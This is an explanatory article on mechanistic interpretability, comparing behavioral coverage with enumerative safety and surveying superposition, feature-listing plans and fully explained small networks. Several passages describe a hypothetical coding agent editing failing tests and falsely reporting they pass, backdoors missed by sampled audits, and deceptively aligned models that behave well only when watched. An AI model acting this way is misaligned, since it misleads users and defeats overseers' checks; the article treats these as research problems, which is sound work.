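# Behavioral coverage and enumerative safety: how much of a language model can be explained

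## What it means to have explained a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its outputs. Most of this work now concerns language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People design a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs are good. Because nobody writes the resulting program, researchers have to discover afterwards what those numbers compute together. They have succeeded in explaining small pieces, but it is much less clear how much of any large model they can explain, partly because they have no agreed unit for measuring how much has been explained.

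There are two main standards for having explained a language model. Behavioral coverage is the share of a model's prompts or behaviors for which researchers have a satisfying account of the internal steps. Enumerative safety is the plan to list every feature the model uses (roughly, a feature is one thing the model represents internally) and check that none contributes to anything dangerous. Coverage can rise gradually, but enumeration works more like a proof, so an incomplete list may show very little about whether the model is safe.

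### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs new tokens one at a time. Each token position has a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates step by step. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two kinds of layer: attention layers move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information within each position. Every layer adds its output to the list, so the list at any depth is the sum of the starting values and the outputs of all the layers so far. This lets researchers examine the layers' contributions separately.

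An activation is any number or list of numbers that the model computes between its input and its output. A neuron is one hidden unit of a layer. It takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function (in the original design, one that turns negative values into zero) and outputs a single number.

According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), neurons in large language models rarely seem to represent one recognizable thing, such as the color blue. The typical neuron appears to be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers have therefore mostly looked for features instead. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the model represents internally. Researchers usually assume that it corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is a fixed pattern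 across many neurons. If two features with directions W₁ and W₂ are present at strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The definition of a feature is still loose, which matters for any attempt to count features. Elhage and colleagues weighed three versions without committing firmly to any.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a tiny network to store five made-up features in two internal numbers and then recover all five. When all the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was mostly absent, the network stored more than two, but they interfered with each other, so one active feature made others look slightly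 active. In large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which neurons became polysemantic even though the network had enough of them to give each feature its own.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If superposition holds, this should separate the overlapping directions into features that a person can inspect and label.

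A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. One well-studied circuit continues repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, a model with this circuit predicts C. The circuit uses two attention heads, units that run in parallel with others in the same attention layer, and one head is in an earlier layer than the other. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so C's position holds information about the B before it. At the second B, the later head attends to C's position because it holds that information, which lets the model predict C.

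The standard way to test an explanation like that is ablation. Researchers remove a component's output, or replace it with something neutral such as its average value, and see how the model's behavior changes. In small models built only from attention layers, as Barez and colleagues recount, ablation experiments confirmed that the later heads contribute to learning from patterns in the prompt. Such tests probe an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it describes the computation the model actually performs.

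### How strict an explanation has to be

Researchers mean different things when they say a network has been explained. The strictest definition comes from the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), which describes the field's aim as completely specifying a network's computation, potentially in a form as explicit as pseudocode (an informal notation for writing out algorithms). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) counts knowledge of a network's mechanisms as understanding if it lets someone predict the network's behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling the network. Allowing any practical goal makes this standard much easier to meet. For example, a researcher who can suppress a model's refusals by editing one direction in its activations has achieved a practical goal, but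 may still have little idea how the model comes to refuse.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behavior and a distribution of examples, which matters for any attempt at measurement. For example, researchers explain how a model continues repeated sequences in texts of a certain kind. The explanation must also predict the model's behavior on new examples and be testable by intervention. These requirements rule out much that looks like an explanation. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, can find the property where the model doesn't use it.

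A mechanistic account explains a model's output by the internal steps that produced it and has been checked by intervening on those steps.

### Coverage as a number

With a standard for accounts in hand, coverage is a weighted average:

C = Σₓ w(x) · 1[score(x) ≥ t]

The sum runs over prompts x. The weight w(x) is how much prompt x counts, and the weights add up to 1. The score measures the quality of the account of the model's behavior on x, and t is the passing mark. The bracketed term equals 1 if the account passes and 0 if it fails. If 1,000 prompts have equal weight and the account passes for 250 of them, C is 25%.

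Somebody has to choose the weights, the score and the threshold, and a bare percentage conceals all of these choices.

Coverage can depend heavily on how prompts are weighted. Suppose a method gives good accounts of half of all arithmetic prompts and a tenth of all requests for essays. If arithmetic carries 80% of the weight and essays the rest, coverage is 42%. If arithmetic carries 10%, coverage is 14% for the same model and method. Weighting by actual use is the natural choice for describing a model's ordinary operation, but it gives almost no weight to the rare prompts on which a model might do something terrible, so weighting by potential harm is also reasonable. Much published work uses neither weighting. Barez and colleagues complain of cherry-picking, in which researchers present selected examples and leave out the failures and the coverage statistics. Lindsey and colleagues, who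 reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, did acknowledge that the cases they highlighted were a biased sample.

Barez and colleagues propose a formula for behavioral coverage that is a special case of the one above. They take prompts that all exercise a single behavior, replace the activations of one fixed set of components on each prompt, and measure the share of prompts on which the model's measured performance shifts by at least some minimum amount. A computer can do this without human help, which is a big advantage, but the test is very easy to pass on its own. Knocking out an entire layer would probably shift the output on nearly every prompt, giving coverage close to 100% without explaining anything. Their framework also tests whether the chosen components suffice for the behavior when everything else is neutralized, whether the effect is specific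 to that behavior, and whether people who have the explanation predict the model better on new inputs than people who lack it. Any of these tests could provide the score in the formula above, and they may give different results on the same prompt.

The threshold is the crudest of the choices. If the accounts of five prompts score 0.95, 0.8, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.3, coverage is 80% at a threshold of 0.5 and 20% at a threshold of 0.9. Researchers with a continuous score would do better to publish the whole curve of coverage against threshold, or at least to fix the threshold before they look at the results. A threshold also discards information about what is missing from the accounts that pass, so coverage can be 100% at a lenient threshold even when much of the computation on every prompt is unexplained.

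### Random samples and rare behavior

Nobody can compute the sum over every possible prompt, so researchers estimate coverage from a sample. If they draw 40 prompts at random from a log of a model's use and find passing accounts for 10 of them, the estimate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 40% by the Wilson formula. With 400 prompts and 100 successes, the interval narrows to about 21% to 29%. These intervals are valid only if the prompts are drawn at random, not picked by hand.

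A few hundred random prompts are enough to estimate an average tolerably well, but putting a tight bound on rare behavior takes many more. Suppose researchers study 3,000 random prompts thoroughly and never find a particular mechanism active. If the mechanism were active on 1 prompt in 1,000, the chance of missing it every time would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. So the sample supports, at 95% confidence, only the claim that the mechanism is active on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 prompts. A sample of this size would miss a mechanism active on 1 prompt in 10,000 about three times in four, yet in a service that handles a million prompts a day, that mechanism would be active about 100 times daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million prompts, each explained well enough to rule out the mechanism in the unexplained remainder.

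Language models do contain things that rare. Elhage and colleagues observe that models know about people with only modest public presences, including several of the researchers themselves, whose names presumably appear less than once per million tokens. The bound also applies only to the distribution from which the sample came, and a user trying to trigger a harmful mechanism does not choose prompts at random.

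### How the two endpoints come apart

Enumerative safety is an attempt to avoid this problem by listing the model's features instead of prompts. The essay *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, which opposes the idea, credits the phrase to Neel Nanda, though Elhage and colleagues had described the plan in 2022. The plan can work only if the list includes every feature the model uses and no feature on the list takes part in a harmful mechanism.

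Enumerative safety is attractive because it makes claims about everything in the model, whereas behavioral coverage is a claim about an average. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) points out that machine learning normally deals in expected values over a distribution, while a promise that a model will never lie concerns the worst case, including inputs unlike any that researchers have tried. A complete set of features might let researchers check something that bears on all of the model's behavior. Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative. It also assumes that a large enough catalog of features would completely describe the model, an assumption that *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* spells out.

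A project could reach either goal and miss the other. Suppose a model has a backdoor that makes it write insecure code when the prompt contains one particular string of characters. Researchers draw 3,000 prompts from ordinary use and produce an excellent account of every one, so coverage in the sample is 100%. But none of the prompts contains the string, so the backdoor is never active and nobody lists the feature that detects the string.

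Barez and colleagues describe a similar trap with a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computations and announces that it found no deception circuit, when the circuit is in the other 70%. They want researchers to state the share they examined and limit their claims to it. For example, a team could report that it found no such circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, which estimate how much each component contributed to the output.

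Anyone can print out all the neurons and connections in a model with published weights. The printout is a complete parts list of a kind, but it explains nothing. Labels help, but they can leave out how the model uses a feature. Suppose a sparse autoencoder delivered every feature in a model with an accurate label, and one label read "weapons". You couldn't tell from the label whether the feature helps the model refuse a request or comply with it. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* compares features to atoms, whose individual danger is a poor guide to the danger of what they form when assembled. Lindsey and colleagues are far more hopeful about the field, but they agree that finding the building blocks is not sufficient without knowing how they interact. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing what its parts do and how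 they interact, and validating those descriptions. A list of labeled features can leave out the interactions, which a mechanistic account of a behavior has to include.

Partial success is also worth more for behavioral coverage than for enumerative safety. Going from 10% to 25% coverage is progress if the weights, score and threshold stay the same. But a list of 90% of a model's features gives much less than 90% of the assurance of a full list, because the safety argument depends on no feature being missing, and the missing features are likely to be the rare ones.

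Some published results report the share of prompts explained, while others report the share of features, neurons, or a model's predictive performance. A high share on one of these measures is weak evidence of a high share on another. For each of the nine cases below, we therefore need to establish what the researchers counted, what they accepted as explained, and what share met that standard.

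## The proposal to list every feature and check each one

The plan to list every feature began with networks far smaller than any language model. Elhage and colleagues trained these networks to find out whether superposition could happen, and under what conditions. They were also motivated by safety. They thought a full list of features was the most promising way to show that a model would never do certain harmful things, and superposition made such a list hard to produce.

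### A toy model of overlapping features

The toy network takes a list x of n made-up features, squeezes it into a smaller number m of hidden values h, and tries to recover the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden space. Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU is the function that turns negative values into zero. Each feature is absent (zero) with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

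L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is Wᵢ·Wⱼ, which measures how much the directions of features i and j overlap. If only feature j is active, the output for any other feature i is ReLU((Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ), which should be zero. A negative overlap causes no error here, because ReLU removes it. A slightly negative bias can also remove a small positive overlap. Without ReLU, every overlap adds to the error, and a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

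The trade-off appears even with two features and one hidden value. Let W = [1, −1], so that the features point in opposite directions. If the first feature has strength 0.8 and the second is absent, the hidden value is 0.8 and the raw outputs are 0.8 and −0.8. ReLU changes the −0.8 to 0, so both outputs are correct. If the strengths are 0.8 and 0.6, the hidden value is 0.2 and the outputs after ReLU are 0.2 and 0, both wrong.

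So this arrangement fails only when both features are active. Suppose the features are equally important and each is active with probability p = 1 − S. Storing both in opposite directions, a form of superposition, gives an average squared error of p²/3. Storing one perfectly and always guessing the average for the other gives p/3 − p²/4. Superposition gives the smaller error when p is below 4/7. At p = 10%, the errors are about 0.003 and 0.031, so superposition is better by a factor of nine. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance and found a sudden switch between arrangements like these, which they call a phase change.

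The network with five features and two hidden values also stores more features as they become sparser. At 80% sparsity it stores four, in two opposite pairs. At 90% it stores all five, in directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The chance that two or more features are active at once falls from 26% at 80% sparsity to 8% at 90%, so overlapping directions interfere less often. In the pentagon, each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with each of its two neighbors and −0.81 with each of the other two. ReLU removes the effect of the negative overlaps. The network learns a negative bias to remove the effect of the positive ones, and lengthens the directions to make up for what the bias subtracts.

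### Why a list of neurons is not enough

If every feature had its own neuron, we could list the features by listing the neurons. Elhage and colleagues tested when this holds by training networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Doing this exactly takes two neurons per feature, one for ReLU(x) and one for ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons are enough for only 20 features. When each feature was active at least 30% of the time, every neuron served a single feature. At 1%, some neurons were polysemantic, meaning they served several features, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic.

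The cases in between are hard to list accurately. Many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and some secondary features with smaller weights. A researcher who labels such a neuron from its strongest activations will see only the primary feature, so the neuron will seem to have just one.

Finding features one at a time and removing each from the activations doesn't work either. In the pentagon, removing one feature's direction reduces the plane to a line, which also removes part of each of the other four features. Researchers also can't try every direction, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

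A result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a tighter limit on how many features a network like this could store and recover. Leaving out a constant factor, the limit is m/(p ln(1/p)) features in m dimensions, where p is the fraction of the time each feature is active. This allows about 145 features per dimension if each is active one time in 1,000, and about 72,000 if each is active one time in a million. These are upper limits, but they show how much longer a list of features could be than a list of neurons.

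Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated parts of the toy results, but it is harder to know how much of this carries over to real models. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to generalize but were much less sure that the tidy geometry would, and later neuron studies challenge the assumption that single neurons are mostly uninterpretable. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to measure superposition, though the accuracy of the measurement depends on the features the autoencoder finds. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that in small toy models with 1,000 features, the more frequent features tended to be better represented, and most features had a vector with length close to either 1 or 0. It is therefore fairly clear which features belong on the list for those models,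 but less clear that a real language model has one definite list.

### From a list to a safety claim

Nobody can test a model on every input, so Elhage and colleagues proposed making claims about every feature instead. A model has a finite number of features, so researchers who had all of them could in principle check each one and conclude something about the whole model, including behavior that nobody had thought to test for.

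They recognized that the simplest version of this would fail. It would be easy to read down a complete list and find that it contained no feature for deceptive behavior, but a capable model will almost certainly have one. It needs to represent deception to summarize a spy novel or to warn a user about a phishing email. In a footnote, they therefore suggest a subtler claim, which one could write as follows:

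For every feature f: if f represents deceptive behavior, then f takes no part in circuits X, Y or Z.

X might be the circuit that decides what to tell a user about the model's own work. The deception feature could be active while the model discusses the novel, as long as it never feeds into X. This is a better target, but it requires much more than a list of features. Researchers would have to identify X, Y and Z, trace everything that feeds into them, and show that deception could do harm only through these circuits.

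Olah (2023) makes the same argument in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. The goal is to be able to say that the model will never deliberately do some harmful thing in any situation it could be in. Olah's best guess was that researchers could get there by showing that no feature takes part in deliberately causing that behavior, which is again a claim about circuits. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an Anthropic study of Claude 3 Sonnet, takes a similar view of actual features. It describes features for deception, power seeking and unsafe code that influence the model's outputs, but it does not treat their mere existence as evidence of danger and suggests that a satisfactory analysis would need to include the circuits they belong to.

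Superposition also undermines cruder safety checks. A check for deception, for example, might measure whether a model's activations resemble those it produces on known examples of deception. Features unrelated to deception can also produce a high resemblance if their directions overlap with those of deception-related features.

Elhage and colleagues called any method that can list all the features a "solution to superposition". The name "enumerative safety" was in use two months later, in November 2022. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), a summary of discussions between several research groups, uses it for a hope held by researchers at Anthropic. It is unclear from the post who coined the phrase, since Neel Nanda commented on it, as did Olah and Tristan Hume of Anthropic. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*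 defines enumerative safety as the ambitious idea of understanding every feature and checking each one for undesirable behavior such as deception.

Nanda's short definition leaves out circuits, whereas Conjecture gives versions with and without them. Much of the later criticism makes most sense as an attack on the version without circuits. Conjecture also mentions the easier option of checking only a random sample of features, or only the safety-critical parts of the model. A random sample would support a statistical claim about features but could easily miss a handful of dangerous ones.

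### Three ways to get the list

Elhage and colleagues describe three ways to list a model's features and think all of them would work if researchers accepted a much weaker model.

One approach is to train models without superposition. This is easy in the toy networks. Adding a penalty λ‖h‖₁, proportional to the total size of the hidden activations, makes the network drop its less important features and give the others their own neurons, but it also increases the error. The increase could be large for a language model, since a network with superposition may perform as well as a much larger network without it.

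There may be ways to avoid superposition while losing less performance. In a mixture-of-experts model, the neurons are divided into blocks and only a few blocks run on any given token, so neurons for German don't have to run on French text. Such a model can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, which reduces the pressure for features to share neurons. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer trained toy models with no polysemantic neurons and found that, at least in some limits, this may not reduce performance at all. The sudden switches in the toy networks also suggest that superposition can disappear completely and not just shrink.

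The second route leaves the model unchanged and finds the features afterwards. Researchers record a layer's activations on many inputs and stack them into a table H, with one row per input. They then look for two tables, A and B, whose product is close to H. B is a dictionary with one row for each feature's direction, and A records how active each feature is on each input. Most entries in A must be zero. The dictionary has more directions than the layer has neurons, so mathematicians call it an overcomplete basis. A sparse autoencoder is one way to find it. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture soon had some success with one on artificial data, where they could check the result against the known features.

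This doesn't damage the model, which is probably why so much later work took this route. But a feature that is never active in the recorded inputs does not show up in H. If a feature is active on one token in 100 million and researchers record 100 million tokens, they have a 37% chance of missing it. Even if they record it once or twice, they have very little data for learning its direction. There may be many features this rare. Olah guessed in the talk that his own name, which many models have learned, might come up once in 100 million or a billion tokens.

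The third route combines the other two by training a model with somewhat less superposition and then decoding what remains. Elhage and colleagues argue that a small reduction in superposition should barely raise the model's error, because training tends to settle at the amount of superposition where the error is lowest, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum. The argument does not establish how far researchers could reduce superposition before the error rose seriously. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, was a good way to adjust the amount of superposition.

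### The size of the checking job

Suppose one of these routes works and produces 10 million labeled features. If 99% of the labels are correct, 100,000 are wrong.

Most wrong labels would be harmless. The ones that matter make dangerous features look safe. Suppose that 1,000 of the features relate to deception. At 99% accuracy, about 10 of them would have wrong labels, and the chance that all 1,000 are right would be about 1 in 23,000 if the errors are independent. To have a 95% chance of labeling them all correctly, researchers would need an error rate of about 1 in 20,000. Errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly, because the labeler has fewer examples of rare features.

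Interactions between features are harder to check than single features because there are far more of them. Ten million features form about 5 × 10¹³ pairs, which a computer could feasibly check in about 19 months at a million pairs per second. But some circuits depend on three features together, and there are about 1.7 × 10²⁰ triples. Checking them at the same rate would take more than five million years.

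Nobody would check every pair of features, because most features probably have almost no effect on each other, and it should take little computation to identify many of these pairs from the model's weights. If each feature interacted appreciably with only 100 others, there would be 500 million pairs to check. The safety claim would then depend on the weak interactions being safe to ignore, even when many of them add up.

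Olah hoped the features would turn out to be organized. *Interpretability Dreams* describes families of features that differ in one or two respects and otherwise work the same way. Image models have families of curve detectors, one for each orientation, and the weights that connect them follow the same pattern. The paper's example from language models is neurons for a particular token in a particular language, which form a family that varies by token and by language. A large database can be understandable despite its many entries because it has a structure, and the same might be true of a network. If the 10 million features fell into families of 1,000, there would be 10,000 families and about 50 million pairs of families.

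Features might also form regions based on how strongly they connect to one another, a bit like areas of the brain. Olah thinks superposition would hide this structure, because a network does best when it overlaps unrelated features.

Families of features would make a model much easier to understand, but they help less with guaranteeing that it is safe. Researchers who check only the pattern and a few members are trusting that the other members follow it, and a safety check ought to find any exceptions. Most of Olah's evidence also comes from image models. Olah gave the whole plan a significant chance of not working, and had described it in the talk a few months earlier as wild and kind of crazy. At that point Olah was more worried about superposition than about size, partly because AI could take over much of the labeling. But anyone who uses one AI to audit another needs some reason to trust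 the auditor.

### Whether a complete list would be enough

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the critic who compared features to atoms, argued in 2023 that the plan could never work. Several of his objections would apply even to a complete list of features with perfect labels.

The first objection is that no feature is dangerous in itself. For example, the label "weapons" doesn't reveal whether a feature helps a model refuse or comply. This is a valid objection to reading down a list of labels, but Elhage and colleagues had already conceded it in their footnote. The circuit version only requires tracing what such a feature affects. The objection does show that the safety argument depends almost entirely on the circuits, with listing the features as a preparatory step.

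Segerie also argued that the dangerous properties of a model are high-level abilities, such as hacking, sycophancy or situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances). *Critiques of Interpretability*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, makes the same point. Situational awareness probably draws on features for the date, the location and what the user needs, and removing them would make the model a less useful assistant.

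The circuit version helps somewhat. If an ability is dangerous only in some uses, researchers could try to show that the features behind it never reach the circuits for those uses. But the same circuits may serve both harmless and dangerous uses. A model that finds a security flaw in order to fix it presumably does much the same computation, up to the last steps, as one that finds it in order to break in. A list of features doesn't show where the harmless part of the computation ends, so researchers would have to determine that separately.

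In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie, Dmitry Vaintrob agrees that understanding a model completely, down to its neurons, is neither likely nor desirable, and argues that it may be unnecessary because of a separation of scales. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand by treating it as rods and joints. The arrangement of atoms in the steel matters only through a few large-scale quantities such as strain and heat. Neural networks might have a similar separation, with simple copying circuits at the bottom, things like grammatical parsing or chess positions further up, and deception near the top. If only a few high-level behaviors are active on each token, a monitor could check every token for deception with little computation, without anyone listing the lower-level processes.

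This is a reasonable defense of interpretability, but it means giving up on enumerative safety. A monitor checks what the model is doing on the current input, whereas the list was supposed to support a claim about all inputs in advance. Also, nobody has shown that large networks have scales that separate this cleanly. Vaintrob offers the picture as a plausible story to answer a sweeping criticism, and doesn't consider it more than 50% likely.

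More troubling, a system could deceive people even if none of its parts is dangerous. Segerie attributes this to optimization pressure and to complex interactions between a model and its environment. For example, a coding agent that has learned to make failing tests pass might have features for failing tests, for editing files and for choosing the quicker of two methods. If editing the test is quicker than fixing the code, the agent could do that and report that all tests pass. This would mislead the user without requiring a feature for deceptive behavior.

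The circuit version does badly on this example because its claim covers only features that represent deceptive behavior. If the agent used no such features, the claim would be true and the user would still be deceived. Researchers could try to repair it by defining the forbidden circuits by what they do, for instance as any circuit that makes a report depend on something other than the facts. They would then need to define a misleading report in terms of the network's internals, but what makes a report misleading might depend partly on the files and instructions the agent encounters, which are outside the network. Vaintrob's monitor would do better if misleading someone were recognizable as a high-level behavior, but no better if it looked like ordinary test fixing.

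Segerie quotes a related point about timing from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. A model could be deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well for now because that serves some other goal, without thinking about deception beforehand. It may follow a general policy of doing what its overseers want whenever they are clearly watching. If it has never had an opportunity to seize power, it has no more reason to plan for one than a factory cleaning robot has to plan for life in a jungle.

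A complete list would include inactive features, so it would reveal a specific plan that the model had stored as a feature, but not one it had yet to make. For a plan not yet made, researchers could at most hope to find the general machinery, such as a circuit that chooses actions and takes input from a feature for being watched. Finding that circuit would be valuable but wouldn't prove much, since a model might use the same feature to be more formal in public. Monitoring suits this case better, because the model would have to start planning at some point and a monitor might detect this in time.

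Vaintrob accepts that a network could in principle hide deceptive behavior so well that finding it would be as hard as breaking a code, in which case no list of features would help. But Vaintrob expects ordinary training to produce networks much less cryptic than this worst case, just as engineers can verify real programs even though no method can verify every possible program.

Segerie later reviewed these arguments and partly changed position, mostly on feasibility. Sparse autoencoders had worked surprisingly well, and Segerie thought the 2023 post had perhaps been wrong about whether features could be listed, and that enumerative safety might be an endgame for interpretability after all. But Segerie still saw no clear way to get from an autoencoder's features to a safety argument. Segerie expected that if a model had a backdoor that the autoencoder's training text never triggered, no feature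 for the deception would appear.

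## Small networks that have been explained in full

Nobody has a complete list of a large language model's features, so arguments about what such a list could prove are still partly hypothetical. Researchers have come much closer to fully explaining small networks that do a single task. The best-known example is a network that adds two numbers.

### Adding by turning around a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, much as three hours after 11 on a clock is 2. The network is a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with one attention layer, one MLP layer of 512 neurons and about 227,000 weights. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It memorized those first and did poorly on the rest until about 10,000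 passes through the data, when its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

The trained network places each number on a circle and adds numbers by adding their angles. Suppose it counted modulo 7 instead, so that each number is a seventh of a turn (51.4°) further around than the one before, and had to add 5 and 4.

1. The first layer of weights turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle of one step. This gives −0.22 and −0.97 for the number 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for the number 4.
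2. The attention and MLP layers combine these values using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). The results are −0.22 and 0.97.
3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The answer 2 scores 1. Its neighbors 1 and 3 score 0.62, 0 and 4 score −0.22, and 5 and 6 score −0.90.

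The network therefore answers 2, which is 9 modulo 7.

With 113 numbers on a single circle, the neighbors of the correct answer would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the correct answer's score of 1. The real network adds up the scores from five circles, on which one step is 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a turn. Only the correct answer scores high on all five. With equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 in total and an answer off by one scores about −2.

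### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues tested this account mostly by replacing parts of the network with what the algorithm predicts. The network produces about 1.4 million scores, one for each possible answer to each pair of inputs, and a weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of their variance. Replacing these scores with that sum reduced the test loss (a measure of error) from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

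Ablations gave similar results. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. If the network uses this algorithm, its output weights should also read only ten directions in the MLP layer, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Deleting those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess. So the parts of the network outside this explanation seem to do slight harm, perhaps because they are remnants of memorization.

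The fit is looser for individual neurons. A simple formula in a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged, but the other 79 neurons kept their real values in that test. The share explained is about 85% if we count neurons, 95% if we count the variance of the scores, and close to 100% if we count inputs on which the algorithm gives the same answer as the network.

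The account also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the key frequencies during training and found that the circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Accuracy then jumped as weight decay removed the memorized answers. This is good evidence for the account, because nobody designed the account to predict when the network would improve.

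Nanda and colleagues showed what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but not how neurons that only add and apply ReLU produce the products in step 2. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this for a variant of the network that adds modulo 59. The variant attends equally to both numbers, so it averages their two points on the circle. The average lies in the direction halfway between them, and the MLP layer then doubles the angle. In the example above, 5 and 4 are at 257° and 206°, so halfway is 231°. Doubling gives 463°, which is the same direction as 103°, the angle of the number 2.

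Each neuron has a preferred angle φ, and its output weights sit at almost exactly twice that angle. The preferred angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is like adding up thin rectangles to find the area under a curve. With infinitely many neurons the sum would be

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c)),

where k is the angle of one step and the integral runs over a full circle. The right-hand side is the score from step 3. Yip and colleagues could then bound the layer's error from its weights, without running it on all 3,481 pairs of inputs, and they confirmed the pattern in another 150 networks.

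Researchers have since extended this kind of account to related tasks. Networks that multiply modulo a prime had looked much messier because they seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they looked this way because they had been analyzed with the waves suited to addition. The networks use logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures. Different training settings can produce different-looking circuits for the same addition task, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that they all implement one abstract algorithm.

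### From an account to a proof

An ablation test measures a network's average performance when researchers replace the parts they can't explain with typical values. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used an explanation of how a network works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all possible inputs.

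One study examined 151 networks trained to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. Each network has one attention head and no MLP layer, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. The head gives any number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest number gets most of the attention. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output.

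Each proof consists of a program that computes b from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that b can't exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Where the explanation of the network leaves something unspecified, the program must use the values that would lower accuracy most. A proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and its tightness is b divided by the true accuracy.

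Neither number measures understanding by itself. Running the network on every input gives a perfectly tight bound but requires no understanding, and anyone can prove at no cost that accuracy is at least 0%. Understanding should make it possible to have a short proof with a bound that is still fairly tight. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, of which three show the pattern:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
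|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | about 141 trillion | about 1.1 billion |
| Use part of the account | 95.31% | about 34 million | about 16,000 |
| Use all of the account | 70.2% | about 2 million | about 8,000 |

The unexplained dimensions are the numbers someone would still have to measure to determine the network's behavior after accepting the structure the proof assumes. A proof that runs the network on every input assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 numbers, one per possible output, for each of the 16.8 million inputs.

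The second proof is about four million times shorter because a property of these networks lets it check far fewer cases. To certify the sequence 9, 3, 5, 7, it only needs to check simpler sequences that keep 9 as the largest number and 7 as the last, and that contain at most one other value from the original. The proof leaves up to 787,000 inputs without a guarantee, although the networks get only about 13,000 wrong on average.

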